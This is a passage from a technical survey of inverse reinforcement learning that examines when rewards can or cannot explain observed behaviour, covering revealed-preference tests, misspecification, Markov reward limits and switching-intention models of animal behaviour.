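and the same for the other two pairs. If we add the three equations, every reward on the right appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the right-hand sides sum to zero. Each log-odds on the left is ln 9, about 2.197, and the three sum to 6.59. No rewards on outcomes can fit this chooser, and a different λ only multiplies the 6.59 by another positive number. An IRL algorithm would still return some rewards, but they would not reproduce the choices.

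Developers use the Bradley–Terry model to turn people's comparisons between answers into a reward. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that an exact reward exists under this model if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. This condition is harder to meet when there are more options. Ten options make 45 pairs, but their rewards have only nine independent differences, so the observed choices must satisfy 36 independent conditions for an exact reward to exist.

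The paper focuses on people who pay closer attention to some comparisons than to others. Their answers will generally violate the condition, so a violation may come from a wrong model of how choices follow from rewards. Even so, no reward would explain the cyclic chooser's answers, at least if inattention only weakens a preference without reversing it, because no ranking puts A above B, B above C and C above A.

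Under strict optimality, the cyclic chooser does maximize a reward. If A, B and C are all worth the same, any choice between them is optimal, including a cycle. Soft optimality rules this out because equal rewards would make the policy choose each option with equal probability. So whether a restricted class of rewards excludes any policy depends on the behavioural model as well as on the class.

A reward that depends on the menu can fit the choices again. A is then worth −0.105 when the alternative is B and −2.303 when the alternative is C, and similarly for the others. This is the existence theorem again, with the menu as the state and the option as the action. The analyst now fits three choice probabilities with six numbers, and the fit doesn't predict choices from a new menu, such as all three options at once. Luce's 1959 theorem, which *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) restates,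 covers larger menus. When every option has some chance of being picked, one fixed value per option explains all the choices if and only if the odds between two options never depend on what else is available. For the cyclic chooser, fixed values would have to make A nine times as likely as B, B nine times as likely as C, and C nine times as likely as A, which is impossible.

A reward can sometimes reasonably depend on the menu of available options. A polite guest might take a biscuit from a full plate but leave the last one. The analyst can describe this with a reward that depends on the menu, or can count "taking the last biscuit" as a separate outcome. The guest's behaviour doesn't determine which variables belong to the outcome, so the analyst has to decide, and the claim that the guest maximizes some reward is only as strong as that decision.

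In tasks with many steps, the corresponding restriction is a reward that depends on the state and ignores the action. Cao and colleagues show that such a reward exists if and only if some function v solves

λ [log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s)] = γ (E[v(s′) | s, a] − E[v(s′) | s, a₀])

for every state s and action a, where a₀ is any fixed action used for comparison. In other words, the policy may favour one action over another only because of where the two actions lead. With 100 states and 4 actions, this makes 300 equations in 100 unknowns, and an arbitrary policy will almost never satisfy them.

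A policy can fail this test for reasons that have little to do with its objective. For example, a robot might turn around by rotating left nine times in ten, although rotating right would leave it in exactly the same position. Because both actions lead to the same state, a reward on states can fit only a robot that chooses them equally often, so no such reward fits this one. The robot might still plan every route to its charging station perfectly, but an exact existence test counts its harmless habit as a failure, just as it would count a serious incoherence. Trained networks probably have many such quirks, so it seems more useful to ask how much of their behaviour a restricted reward explains than whether it explains all of it.

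### One reward for several environments

We can also strengthen the claim by requiring the same reward to fit the policy in more than one environment. Suppose someone swaps the rooms in the earlier example of the mouse with two doors. If the mouse still goes left, a reward for using the left door fits both layouts. If it switches sides, a reward for being in the original left room fits both. Some combination of these rewards fits any behaviour after the swap, because the analyst has two unknowns (the extra reward for the left door and the extra value of the favoured room) and only two observations.

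Some reward on doors and rooms fits whatever the mouse does in the first two layouts, but there may be none that also fits a third, in which both doors lead to the favoured room. For one reward to fit all three, the log-odds of going left in the third layout must equal the average of the log-odds in the first two. A mouse that chose the favoured room nine times in ten in each of the first two layouts must therefore choose evenly between the doors in the third. If it goes left nine times in ten instead, no single reward on doors and rooms fits all three layouts.

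Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two environments differ enough in their transitions or discount factors, a reward that fits both environments' policies either does not exist or is unique up to an added constant, so v can no longer be chosen freely. In the world with 100 states and 4 actions, the policies in two environments provide 600 independent facts about behaviour, but the reward still has only 400 numbers, so two arbitrary policies will usually have no reward in common.

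Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to check the condition for uniqueness easily, by computing the rank of a matrix. They also prove that if the state includes something the agent cannot influence, such as the weather, no number of environments is enough to identify the reward completely, since a bonus for sunshine doesn't change what the agent should do. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few chosen features makes it easier to identify. It also makes it more likely that no reward of that form fits the expert's behavior, but this doesn't arise in their analysis because they assume, as is usual in IRL, that the expert is optimizing some reward.

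*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who share a reward but discount the future differently. If the analyst assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward fits all the experts or exactly one does, up to a constant, and it may be the wrong one. In the paper's experiments with more than two experts, a common reward existed only for a small set of discount factors. Requiring a shared reward therefore constrains the analyst even when the discount factors are free. However, these experts were built to maximize a shared reward, so the experiments don't show how often one would exist for trained networks.

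For a network, this is a much better test than fitting a reward in one environment. It comes close to testing prediction, because an analyst who fits a reward in two environments and finds that it also fits a third has predicted the behaviour there. The test still has the weakness that the robot example showed. A mouse that wants the favoured room but habitually goes left when the doors are equally good will fail the exact test, even though the reward on rooms explains everything that matters about where it ends up.

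### Objectives that a Markov reward cannot express

IRL normally looks for a *Markov* reward, which may depend on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on the earlier history. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that a designer cannot always write such a reward for the task she has in mind. Some tasks have no Markov reward that expresses them, and this is true for each kind of task the paper considers: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories.

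One of their examples has two states and two actions. The designer wants the agent to use each action in exactly one state but doesn't mind which, so two policies are acceptable. Any reward that makes both policies optimal makes both actions optimal in both states, so the designer cannot exclude a policy that uses the same action everywhere. The same problem arises if she wants a robot on a grid always to move in the same direction but doesn't mind which direction. A reward that makes both "always north" and "always east" optimal also makes zigzagging north and east optimal.

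Such tasks are common. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small worlds, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no reward. A smaller share of the sets had one when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. Researchers can use a linear program to check efficiently whether a reward exists. They can also use it to search for one reward that works in several environments, but Abel and colleagues prove that there may be none even when each environment has a suitable reward of its own.

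These results don't contradict the existence theorem, because a trained network is one policy, not a set of policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that if a task is just one deterministic policy that depends on the current state, some reward always expresses it, and they call this case "rather trivial". The limits appear when the reward must also rank the alternatives correctly. This matters for IRL because an observer should be able to infer from an objective both what the policy does and which other policies would serve the objective nearly as well or defeat it.

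Skalse and Abate prove that when an agent combines several reward functions by some rule, a single Markov reward gives the same ranking of policies only if the rule is a weighted sum. Except in degenerate cases, this excludes putting safety first and using speed only to break ties, maximizing the worst of several scores, and maximizing profit once safety has reached a threshold. Markov rewards also can't express aversion to risk. Someone may prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 or nothing with equal probability, even though the second earns 5.5 on average. No Markov reward gives the same ranking of policies as a utility that is a curved function of the total return. Markov rewards usually can't express requirements about what the agent could have done either, such as always being able to return to the start.

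A reward can express some of these objectives if the analyst adds more information to the state. For example, a mouse might try to keep its totals of food and water level by going for whichever it has had less of. Its choice in a given room depends on its history, so no policy on rooms alone describes its behaviour. If the state includes the running totals, the behaviour is an ordinary policy, and by the existence theorem there is a reward that it maximizes. Another remedy is to use a reward with several components instead of a single number. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that such a reward can pick out any non-degenerate set of deterministic policies.

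A failure to find a reward therefore has two possible explanations. The policy may be a collection of habits that serve no common objective, or it may optimize a definite objective that a Markov reward on the chosen states cannot express. For example, a robot that maximizes speed subject to a strict limit on collisions has as clear an objective as one that maximizes a weighted sum of the two. An analyst who tried only Markov rewards would be wrong to conclude that the robot had no objective because none of them ranked its options correctly.

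### When the planner is unknown

Everything so far assumes a known link between reward and behaviour, usually soft optimality. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They study people, whose systematic mistakes soft optimality treats as preferences. They describe an agent by a reward R and a *planner* p, a function that takes in a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

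If the planner is unknown, any reward is compatible with any policy, because the analyst can choose a planner that returns the observed policy whatever the reward. Watching the agent in more environments helped when the planner was known, but it doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains even if the observer knows the policy perfectly from the start.

The usual remedy for too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward. They show that this preference fails to exclude three degenerate pairs:

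- an indifferent planner, which returns the observed policy whatever the reward, together with a reward of zero;
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, together with one point for whatever the policy does;
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, together with minus one point for whatever the policy does.

The program for the simplest planner-reward pair that fits the policy is already enough to compute the policy, since one can run the planner on the reward. A few more instructions turn a program for the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair, so we can't confidently reject it by preferring short programs. The same reasoning applies to the opposite of the true reward. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward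 adds a few symbols and leaves the behaviour unchanged, so describing an agent as skilfully pursuing a goal is about as simple as describing it as ineptly trying to avoid that goal.

The number of extra instructions this takes depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible pair has a one-letter name and every other pair requires a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as taking a maximum or changing a sign are short. This condition seems fair, although there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language.

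They go on to argue that the sensible description of a person is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify every bias and its strength. They argue this informally and present it as a conjecture, and it applies only to people. For a chess program that searches for winning moves, the sensible description consists of a search procedure and a reward for winning, and it may be about as short as any description can be. But a degenerate description can include the same search. "Work out which move that search would choose, and play it" is an indifferent planner with a reward of zero, and it is only a few symbols longer. So even in the case most favourable to the reward, the two descriptions are almost equally simple.

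The indifferent planner with zero reward amounts to a description of the system as a device, because the reward has no effect and the planner is just the rule that maps inputs to outputs. Every policy can therefore be described both as an agent and as a device, by dividing it into a planner and a reward in different ways. Anyone who wants to compare the two descriptions must first restrict what counts as an agent's planner and what counts as a device's rule. If the device's rule may include a search for the best outcome, the device description will never do much worse than the agent description.

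Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a reward requires *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about rewards or planners that cannot be inferred from behaviour. They think people must share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Researchers can also examine a trained network's computation, which could show whether it contains a planner.

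### Revealed-preference tests

Economists have long had tests of whether any utility function could explain observed behaviour, and some behaviour fails them. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, recommends such tests as a first stage of IRL, before estimating a reward. His example is an observer who wants to know whether an enemy radar is adapting its signals to maximize some utility. Sydney Afriat's classical 1967 test uses prices and purchases to check whether a consumer's choices could be explained by a utility function under which more is always better. This requirement rules out a constant utility, which would explain any set of purchases.

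Suppose apples cost £1 and pears £2, and a shopper spends £4 on two pears. Two apples would have cost only £2, so she must prefer the pears. The next week the prices are reversed, and she spends £4 on two apples when two pears would have cost £2. Now she must prefer the apples. No fixed utility explains both purchases. Afriat's theorem shows that a utility function can explain a shopper's purchases unless they contain a contradiction of this sort, possibly running through a longer cycle of purchases, which is similar to the contradiction in the cyclic chooser's choices.

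Caplin and Dean extended the approach in 2015 to agents who must decide how much attention to give. In their model, the world is in some state x, such as the true content of a photograph. The agent chooses how carefully to look, loses some utility by looking, and then takes the action a with the highest expected utility given what it has seen. The analyst observes only how often each action follows each state, in several conditions or for several agents, indexed by k. These frequencies must satisfy two sets of inequalities.

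The first set has the name NIAS, for "no improving action switches":

Σ_x p_k(x|a) [u_k(x, b) − u_k(x, a)] ≤ 0, for all actions a and b

Here p_k(x|a) is the probability that the state is x when agent k takes action a, and u_k is the agent's utility. The inequality means that the agent could not do better by taking b whenever it now takes a. If someone is paid for correct labels, and most of the photographs she labels "cat" are of dogs, she violates NIAS.

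The other set is NIAC, for "no improving attention cycles". It compares how well each agent does with its own information and with another's:

Σ_a max_b Σ_x p_j(x, a) u_k(x, b) − c_j ≤ Σ_{x,a} p_k(x, a) u_k(x, a) − c_k, for all j and k

The right side is what agent k earns, minus the cost c_k of its attention. The left side is what agent k would earn by making the best use of agent j's information, minus the cost of agent j's attention. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) proved that this condition is a special case of the cycle check in Afriat's test.

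In one example, a participant labels photographs in two sessions, one paying £1 for each correct answer and the other £10. She is right 80 per cent of the time for £1 and 60 per cent of the time for £10, so her average earnings per photograph in the two sessions add up to £0.80 + £6.00 = £6.80. If she had swapped her levels of attention between the sessions, she would have made the same total effort and earned £0.60 + £8.00 = £8.60. Her behaviour is therefore not optimal, however much effort each level of attention takes.

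This failure depends on the analyst knowing the utilities, as Caplin and Dean assumed. An analyst who may choose them can remove the contradiction by proposing that the participant cared more about the £1 session.

### Image classifiers that pass

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification*, applied the test to 200 trained networks of five well-known designs. The networks sorted the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each test treated 20 networks of one design as 20 agents, trained for between 10 and 200 passes through the data. The analyst did not know the utilities and solved for them together with the costs. All five designs passed, and Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy concluded that the networks behave equivalently to utility maximizers with costly attention.

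Passing this version of the test means much less than passing Caplin and Dean's. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy note that a utility of zero for everything, with no cost of attention, satisfies all the inequalities. Because this constant reward always passes, only the margin by which the networks pass can be informative. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also let each network have its own utility. With 20 networks and ten classes, the test has 2,020 free parameters, including one cost per network, to fit only 1,800 independent frequencies of observed behaviour. When they required all 20 networks to share one utility, the networks still passed, but the average margin was about 20 times smaller.

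Any collection of reasonably accurate classifiers will pass. If every network gets a utility of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, NIAS holds as long as cats are the largest group among the images that a network labels "cat", and likewise for the other classes. With the same utilities, NIAC holds if the analyst sets each network's cost equal to its accuracy, because accuracy minus cost is then always zero and no network would gain from a swap. If the networks differ in accuracy, the analyst can also produce a positive margin by giving the more accurate ones higher stakes and adjusting the costs to match. A set of printed tables that assigned labels at random with the same frequencies as the networks would also pass, since the test uses only those frequencies.

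Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy point out that the margin is zero if the labels are uniformly random, and they interpret it as a measure of how informative the networks' decisions are. It describes how well the networks discriminate between images, but leaves open whether they have goals.

The utilities that the method recovers are also unstable. Many utilities fit, so Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy report the sparsest. For the VGG16 network design, this utility puts about 120 times as much weight on labelling trucks correctly as on labelling ships correctly, and they interpret the difference as the networks' priorities. But when the size of the training steps is reduced on a different schedule, the utility for the same design puts about 12 times as much weight on ships as on trucks. Changing the schedule seems unlikely to reverse a classifier's priorities. The numbers more probably reflect small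 differences in error rates and the choice of the sparsest solution.

Their strongest evidence concerns prediction. They trained networks on images with various amounts of added noise, fitted utilities at some noise levels, and interpolated between them to predict how often a network would recognize each class at a level they had left out. The largest error was 5.9 percentage points. This shows more than that some utility fits the networks' behavior, because the prediction could have been wrong. However, the utility changes with the noise level, so the predictions don't come from a fixed objective. They discuss one alternative, interpolating between the networks' weights, but consider it intractable. A simpler alternative would be to interpolate between the measured accuracies, without using utilities. The utilities would support a claim about prediction only if they gave better predictions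 than that, and the same comparison is needed when a language model passes a revealed-preference test.

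## What does inverse reinforcement learning return when there is no single objective?

An IRL algorithm returns a reward for any behaviour, whether or not the behaviour serves an objective. It searches a class of rewards for the one that scores best on some criterion, and there is a best candidate even when all the candidates are bad. If the class is unrestricted, the existence theorem guarantees that some reward fits perfectly. A narrower class may contain no reward that fits, and the reward the algorithm returns then depends on how the method handles the misfit.

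### A policy that follows a signal

Suppose a trained policy chooses between two destinations, A and B. It goes to A with probability 0.9 when a signal is on, and to B with probability 0.9 when the signal is off. The signal doesn't change either destination. The analyst allows only rewards that depend on the destination, so only the difference between the rewards for A and B matters.

If the signal is on 70 per cent of the time, the policy goes to A in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66 per cent of cases. Maximum entropy IRL then returns a reward gap of ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66, in favour of A, and an analyst might report that the policy mildly prefers A. If the signal is on 30 per cent of the time, the same policy goes to A in 34 per cent of cases, and the gap is about 0.66 in favour of B. At 50 per cent, the gap is zero. The policy is the same throughout, so these differences in the fitted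 "objective" come from how often the signal was on in the data.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) formulates maximum entropy IRL as finding the reward with the highest likelihood, averaged over the states in the data. If one reward in the class fits the policy in every state, it has the highest likelihood in each state separately, so the mix of states doesn't matter. Otherwise, the fitted reward is a compromise, and which states it favours depends on the mix. The paper adds that when the assumed decision model is wrong, the fitted reward is still well defined but need not be the agent's own.

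Margin methods require the policy's choices to be optimal, which here leaves only equal rewards for A and B. An analyst could rule out equal rewards by requiring a gap of 1, then accept the reward under which the policy loses least. If A is worth 1 more than B, the policy loses an average of 0.34 per choice by sometimes going to B. If B is worth 1 more, it loses 0.66. The method therefore favours A, but it would favour B if the signal were on 30 per cent of the time. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can match the expert's totals with an imitation that always goes to A on 66 per cent of runs and always goes to B on the rest. This imitation has the same expected reward as the original policy whatever A and B are worth, but it ignores the signal.

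Bayesian IRL returns a distribution over rewards, but more data can concentrate that distribution on a wrong reward. Suppose 66 of 100 choices are for A, and three candidates are equally likely beforehand: a reward that makes A twice as likely as B, one that makes B twice as likely as A, and indifference. The first candidate receives about 99.5 per cent of the posterior probability. With 1,000 choices in the same proportions, it receives practically all of it, even though all three candidates wrongly imply that the signal makes no difference.

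Rawat and Rust explain that economists typically account for random-looking behaviour by assuming that the decision-maker knows something the analyst can't observe, and is choosing optimally given that information. The usual models represent the hidden information as a new, independent random shock to the value of each option every time a choice is made. If the signal changes at random before every choice, the 66:34 split looks just like the effect of such shocks. If the signal stays on for an hour at a time, the policy produces long runs of A followed by long runs of B. Independent shocks would not produce such runs, so an analyst could discover that a variable was missing by checking the order of the choices.

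Once the analyst lets the reward depend on the signal, the fitted gap is ln 9, or about 2.2, in favour of A when the signal is on and in favour of B when it is off. These values no longer depend on the mix, but the analyst now uses two numbers to describe a policy that consists of two probabilities.

### What the theory of wrong models covers

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have worked out how much error IRL can tolerate in its behavioural model. In their framework, an agent has a true reward, and some process turns that reward into behaviour. The analyst assumes a different process and uses it to infer a reward from the behaviour. Skalse and Abate study how far this inferred reward can be from the true one.

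*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives exact conditions under which an analyst can assume the wrong model of the agent's behavior and still recover a usable reward. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality recovers a reward with the right optimal policies if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever the exact probabilities. If the reward must also rank all other policies correctly, the analyst can be wrong only about the value of β. An analyst who assumes maximum causal entropy and needs the same ranking can be wrong only about the weight on the entropy bonus.

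In their later work, Skalse and Abate measured the size of the errors and proved that an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking of policies. For example, an almost indifferent soft-optimal agent chooses A 50.25 per cent of the time if it favours A by 0.01, and 49.75 per cent of the time if it favours B by the same amount. An analyst with a few hundred observations can't tell these opposite preferences apart.

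Skalse and Abate also proved that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can produce a reward that is nearly unrelated to the true one. For example, an analyst could start with any reward function for the mouse, add 900 for entering a certain room, subtract 100 for each further step inside, and subtract 1,000 for the step that leaves. With a discount factor of 0.9, a mouse that enters and leaves on the next step gains 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, and longer visits also come to zero. The addition therefore has no effect on behaviour, and an analyst who assumes 0.9 can't rule it out. If the mouse's actual discount factor is 0.91, the same visit loses it 10, which may outweigh every other reward in the maze. Most algorithms favour small rewards and would probably not return this one, and Skalse and Abate suggest that a narrower reward class might avoid some of these errors. Their theorems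 show that such errors are possible but not how often they occur.

All these results assume that the agent has a true reward. The signal policy has none among the rewards on destinations, so the error can't be measured. Even the most permissive condition, the one for Boltzmann rationality, excludes this policy. It requires a single reward under which the policy's most frequent choice is the best one in every state. A reward on destinations makes the same destination best whether the signal is on or off, but the policy's most frequent choice changes with the signal.

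### Demonstrators who are not optimal

Another approach drops the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) ask the analyst to declare how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best possible return. The method then keeps every reward consistent with all the declared limits.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the analyst declares a shortfall of at most 0.1 per choice for the signal policy. When the signal is on 70 per cent of the time, the method keeps every reward gap from 0.29 in favour of A to 0.15 in favour of B. If the analyst adds data from a period when the signal was on 30 per cent of the time, treating them as a second demonstrator's, only gaps of at most 0.15 in either direction remain. This result is better than a confident preference for A because it correctly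 shows that neither destination is worth much more to the policy than the other.

Kim and colleagues also show that likelihood methods can fail with imperfect demonstrators because they tend to give a high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often, including mistakes. They construct datasets on which a maximum entropy method and a ranking-based method both keep a fixed error, while the new method's error can be made arbitrarily small.

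The guarantees still assume that there is a true reward and that the declared limits are correct. No limit is correct for a network with no objective, because a shortfall only makes sense relative to some reward. The method also cannot show that there is no objective, because a constant reward satisfies any set of limits, so at least one reward always survives. Kim and colleagues recognize that such rewards are uninformative and propose ways to select better ones.

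### Several rewards instead of one

Neuroscientists have a practical reason to give up the single fixed reward, since an animal that is thirsty now may want to rest an hour later. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the reward change during a run:

r_t(s) = Σ_k α_{k,t} · u_k(s)

Each u_k is a *goal map*, which assigns a value to every place, and α_{k,t} is the weight on that map at time t. The method assumes the weights change gradually. For a maze with 127 places and a run of 50 steps, a separate reward for every place and step would require 6,350 numbers, while two goal maps and their weights require 354.

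Ashwood and colleagues applied the method to mice that had moved freely through a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions for seven hours. Ten of the mice were thirsty and could find water at one end point, while ten others were not thirsty and had no water port. The method needs runs that follow a similar course, so they first used a clustering algorithm to select about 200 such runs from each group.

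For the thirsty mice, the method found one map with a high value at the water port and another with a high value at the entrance. The water port was worth more at first, but the entrance was worth more after about six seconds. Adding a third map only repeated the water map, and the fit to held-out runs had already begun to level off at two maps. For the other mice, the method found an entrance map and an "explore" map with value spread over many places in the maze. In both groups, methods with a single fixed reward predicted the held-out runs much worse.

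Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, replaced the gradual change with sudden switches between a few rewards, which they call *intentions*. Their algorithm estimates which intention was active at each step, refits each reward to the steps assigned to it, and repeats. They first tested it on a simulated agent with two policies, one for reaching a goal and one for giving up and going home. The agent had a 30 per cent chance of switching each time it hit a barrier. When limited to one reward, their algorithm returned a blend of the two policies that was closer to the goal-reaching one, while the method of Ashwood and colleagues returned something unlike either. With two rewards, Zhu and colleagues' algorithm recovered both policies and the timing of the switches.

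Later models let the switches depend on more of the past. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the chance of a switch depends on where the animal is, and the reward can depend on where it has just been. Ke, Wu and colleagues simulated an agent that could collect water only once per visit. Of the models they compared, only the one with both kinds of dependence recovered the rewards accurately. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026), Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker use a small neural network with memory to assign the intentions. They applied it to the labyrinth mice and to recordings of a robot arm, and found intentions they could name, such as seeking water, going home and exploring for the mice, and grasping and carrying for the arm.

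Sheng and colleagues take this as a sign that artificial agents also switch between goals. But people operated the robot arm by remote control, so the recordings show how people divide up a task. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise studies people, in repeated games where each player decides how much to contribute to a common pot. None of these results shows whether trained networks switch between a few goals.

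### When more rewards only describe the behaviour again

Adding rewards nearly always improves the fit. Sheng and colleagues report the following log-likelihoods on held-back data, where values closer to zero are better:

| Number of rewards | Mice in the labyrinth | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
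| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

The researchers stopped at three rewards for the mice and four for the arm. With more rewards, the runs split into "unnameable segments", and the new classes for the arm captured brief adjustments of the gripper. The choice is sensible, but it depends on what the researchers could recognize, since choosing by likelihood alone would have given six or more rewards.

The improvement also comes partly from the model's design. In the labyrinth, the network that assigns intentions takes the mouse's current action as input, along with its location. The mouse has four possible actions, so a model with four intentions could use one for each. When the mouse turned left, the network would assign the "turn left" intention, and the model would then give a high probability to turning left. Sheng and colleagues penalized rapid switching in the labyrinth, which discourages this solution,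 but they did not use this penalty for the robot arm.

A more basic problem is that several of these methods allow the reward to depend on the action, so the existence theorem applies again. A model that switches between three such rewards fits exactly as well as one that switches between three arbitrary habits, so a good fit is no evidence for rewards over habits. Similarly, Ke and colleagues prove that when each action leads to a different, certain outcome, their model without history dependence becomes a standard descriptive model of animal behaviour, which switches between patterns of movement and contains no rewards. The method in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) first learns recurring patterns of behaviour with weights that change over time, then converts the weights into a reward by a formula. Because this reward is computed after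 the behavioural model is complete, it can't improve the model's predictions.

Zhu and colleagues found that their method beat that of Ashwood and colleagues even with one intention. They attribute this to a better procedure for solving the inner IRL problem, but part of the advantage could also come from the difference in reward class, since their rewards can depend on the action, while Ashwood and colleagues' goal maps depend only on location.

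Zhu and colleagues' experiment with two water spouts shows how an inferred intention can merely restate a habit. A mouse chose left or right, and the water moved to the other spout once the mouse was choosing correctly most of the time. The state consisted of the mouse's last three choices and whether each had been correct. Zhu and colleagues found an "exploration" intention under which the mouse switched sides whether or not it had just received water. The reward for this intention must favour switching after any outcome, so it only restates the behaviour. The label may still be apt, because the behaviour appeared mainly after the water had moved, when trying the other side was useful. That timing supports calling it exploration, but the fitted reward adds no further evidence.

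Statistical penalties for complexity help to choose the number of rewards. Zhu and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is k ln n − 2 ln L for a model with k parameters, n observations and likelihood L. Lower values are better. The BIC favoured two intentions in the labyrinth. It allowed either two or three in the spout task, and the researchers chose three because that model was easier to interpret biologically.

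Comparing BICs doesn't show whether the policy has rewards at all. For 100 choices by the signal policy, a model with a single reward gap has a BIC of about 133, while one with separate gaps for "signal on" and "signal off" has a BIC of about 74, so the second model is clearly better. But a direct description of the behavior, "go to A nine times in ten when the signal is on, and to B nine times in ten when it is off", has the same BIC as the second model because it has the same likelihood and number of parameters. To distinguish the two, we need either a reward that covers many situations with few numbers or a test in a situation where they predict different choices. The Bayesian comparison of agents and devices includes a complexity penalty in its priors, one of which is on how often goals switch.

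By this standard, the goal maps of Ashwood and colleagues explain more than the signal-dependent gaps do. A policy for a mouse with up to four actions at each of 127 junctions has up to 381 free probabilities, while a goal map has 127 values, and most of the water map's reward is at a single place. From the single assumption that the mouse wants to reach the water port, we can predict which way it will turn at junctions throughout the maze. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had moved a wall and the same map had predicted the new route, but all the runs came from one fixed maze.

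Letting the reward change over time also makes the problem of multiple solutions worse, because many rewards may then fit at every time step. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points this out and proposes looking for solutions with few switches, or with rewards built from the same small set of features. Both restrictions disfavor a model that adds a new reward for every new habit, although a policy with a few long-lasting habits would still satisfy them.

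Measurements other than behaviour can provide an independent check on inferred rewards. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from the movements of mice exploring an arena without any explicit reward, and compared them with dopamine levels recorded in the animals' brains. The correlation between average inferred reward and average dopamine level was about 0.3. This is modest, but the rewards were fitted without the dopamine recordings, so the correlation could have been zero. An analyst could similarly compare the rewards inferred for a trained network with its internal activations.

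An agent may have a single objective even when inverse reinforcement learning clearly recovers several rewards. A mouse that seeks water when thirsty and goes home after drinking may be maximizing one reward, in which water has value only while the mouse is thirsty. Thirst is a reasonable part of the state because it affects what water does for the mouse. The signal has no such connection with the destinations. But if the analyst learned that A contained food only while the signal was on, the signal policy would look like seeking food, and a single reward for food would replace the two gaps.

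### Warning signs in practice

An analyst who fits a reward to a trained network can check for several signs that the reward does not describe an objective.

One sign that a network has no single objective is that the best recovered reward fits its choices much worse than a *cloned policy*, a model trained to predict the network's actions directly. For the signal policy, the average log-likelihood per choice is −0.33 for a clone that takes the signal as an input, −0.64 for the best reward on destinations, and −0.69 for a coin toss. The reward therefore achieves only about 14 per cent of the clone's improvement over chance, even though "prefers A" sounds like a finding. The comparison needs held-back data, since a clone can memorize its training examples, and it is useful only when the reward class is restricted.

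Another is a reward that changes with the mix of situations. The analyst can divide the data by task, time or type of input, fit a reward to each part, and compare the results. The signal policy fails this test, since the gap goes from +0.66 to −0.66. It is better to compare the policies that each reward favours than the raw numbers, because two rewards can look very different and still rank all policies the same way, as in the example of the room with a penalty of 1,000 for leaving. Skalse and Abate use a distance between rewards that is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment.

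The analyst can also train a new policy on the recovered reward and compare its behaviour with the original's. If the reward gap is 0.66 in favour of A, a strictly maximizing policy always goes to A, even when the signal is off and the original goes there only one time in ten. A soft-optimal policy goes to A 66 per cent of the time, which matches the original's overall average but is wrong both when the signal is on and when it is off. The analyst therefore has to compare the policies separately in each situation. Ashwood and colleagues did a check of this kind with simulated mice. Runs generated from their changing rewards closely resembled those of the real mice, more so than runs generated from fixed rewards.

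A policy with a coherent objective can show all of these signs if the analyst has left out a variable such as thirst or assumed the wrong discount factor. The analyst can add the variable, refit the reward, and test it in a situation not used in the fitting. If the policy pursues one objective, then after a few such corrections the reward should predict behaviour in further situations without changes. Each new situation is likely to require another variable if the policy is a collection of habits.

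## Can a Bayesian test tell an agent from a device?

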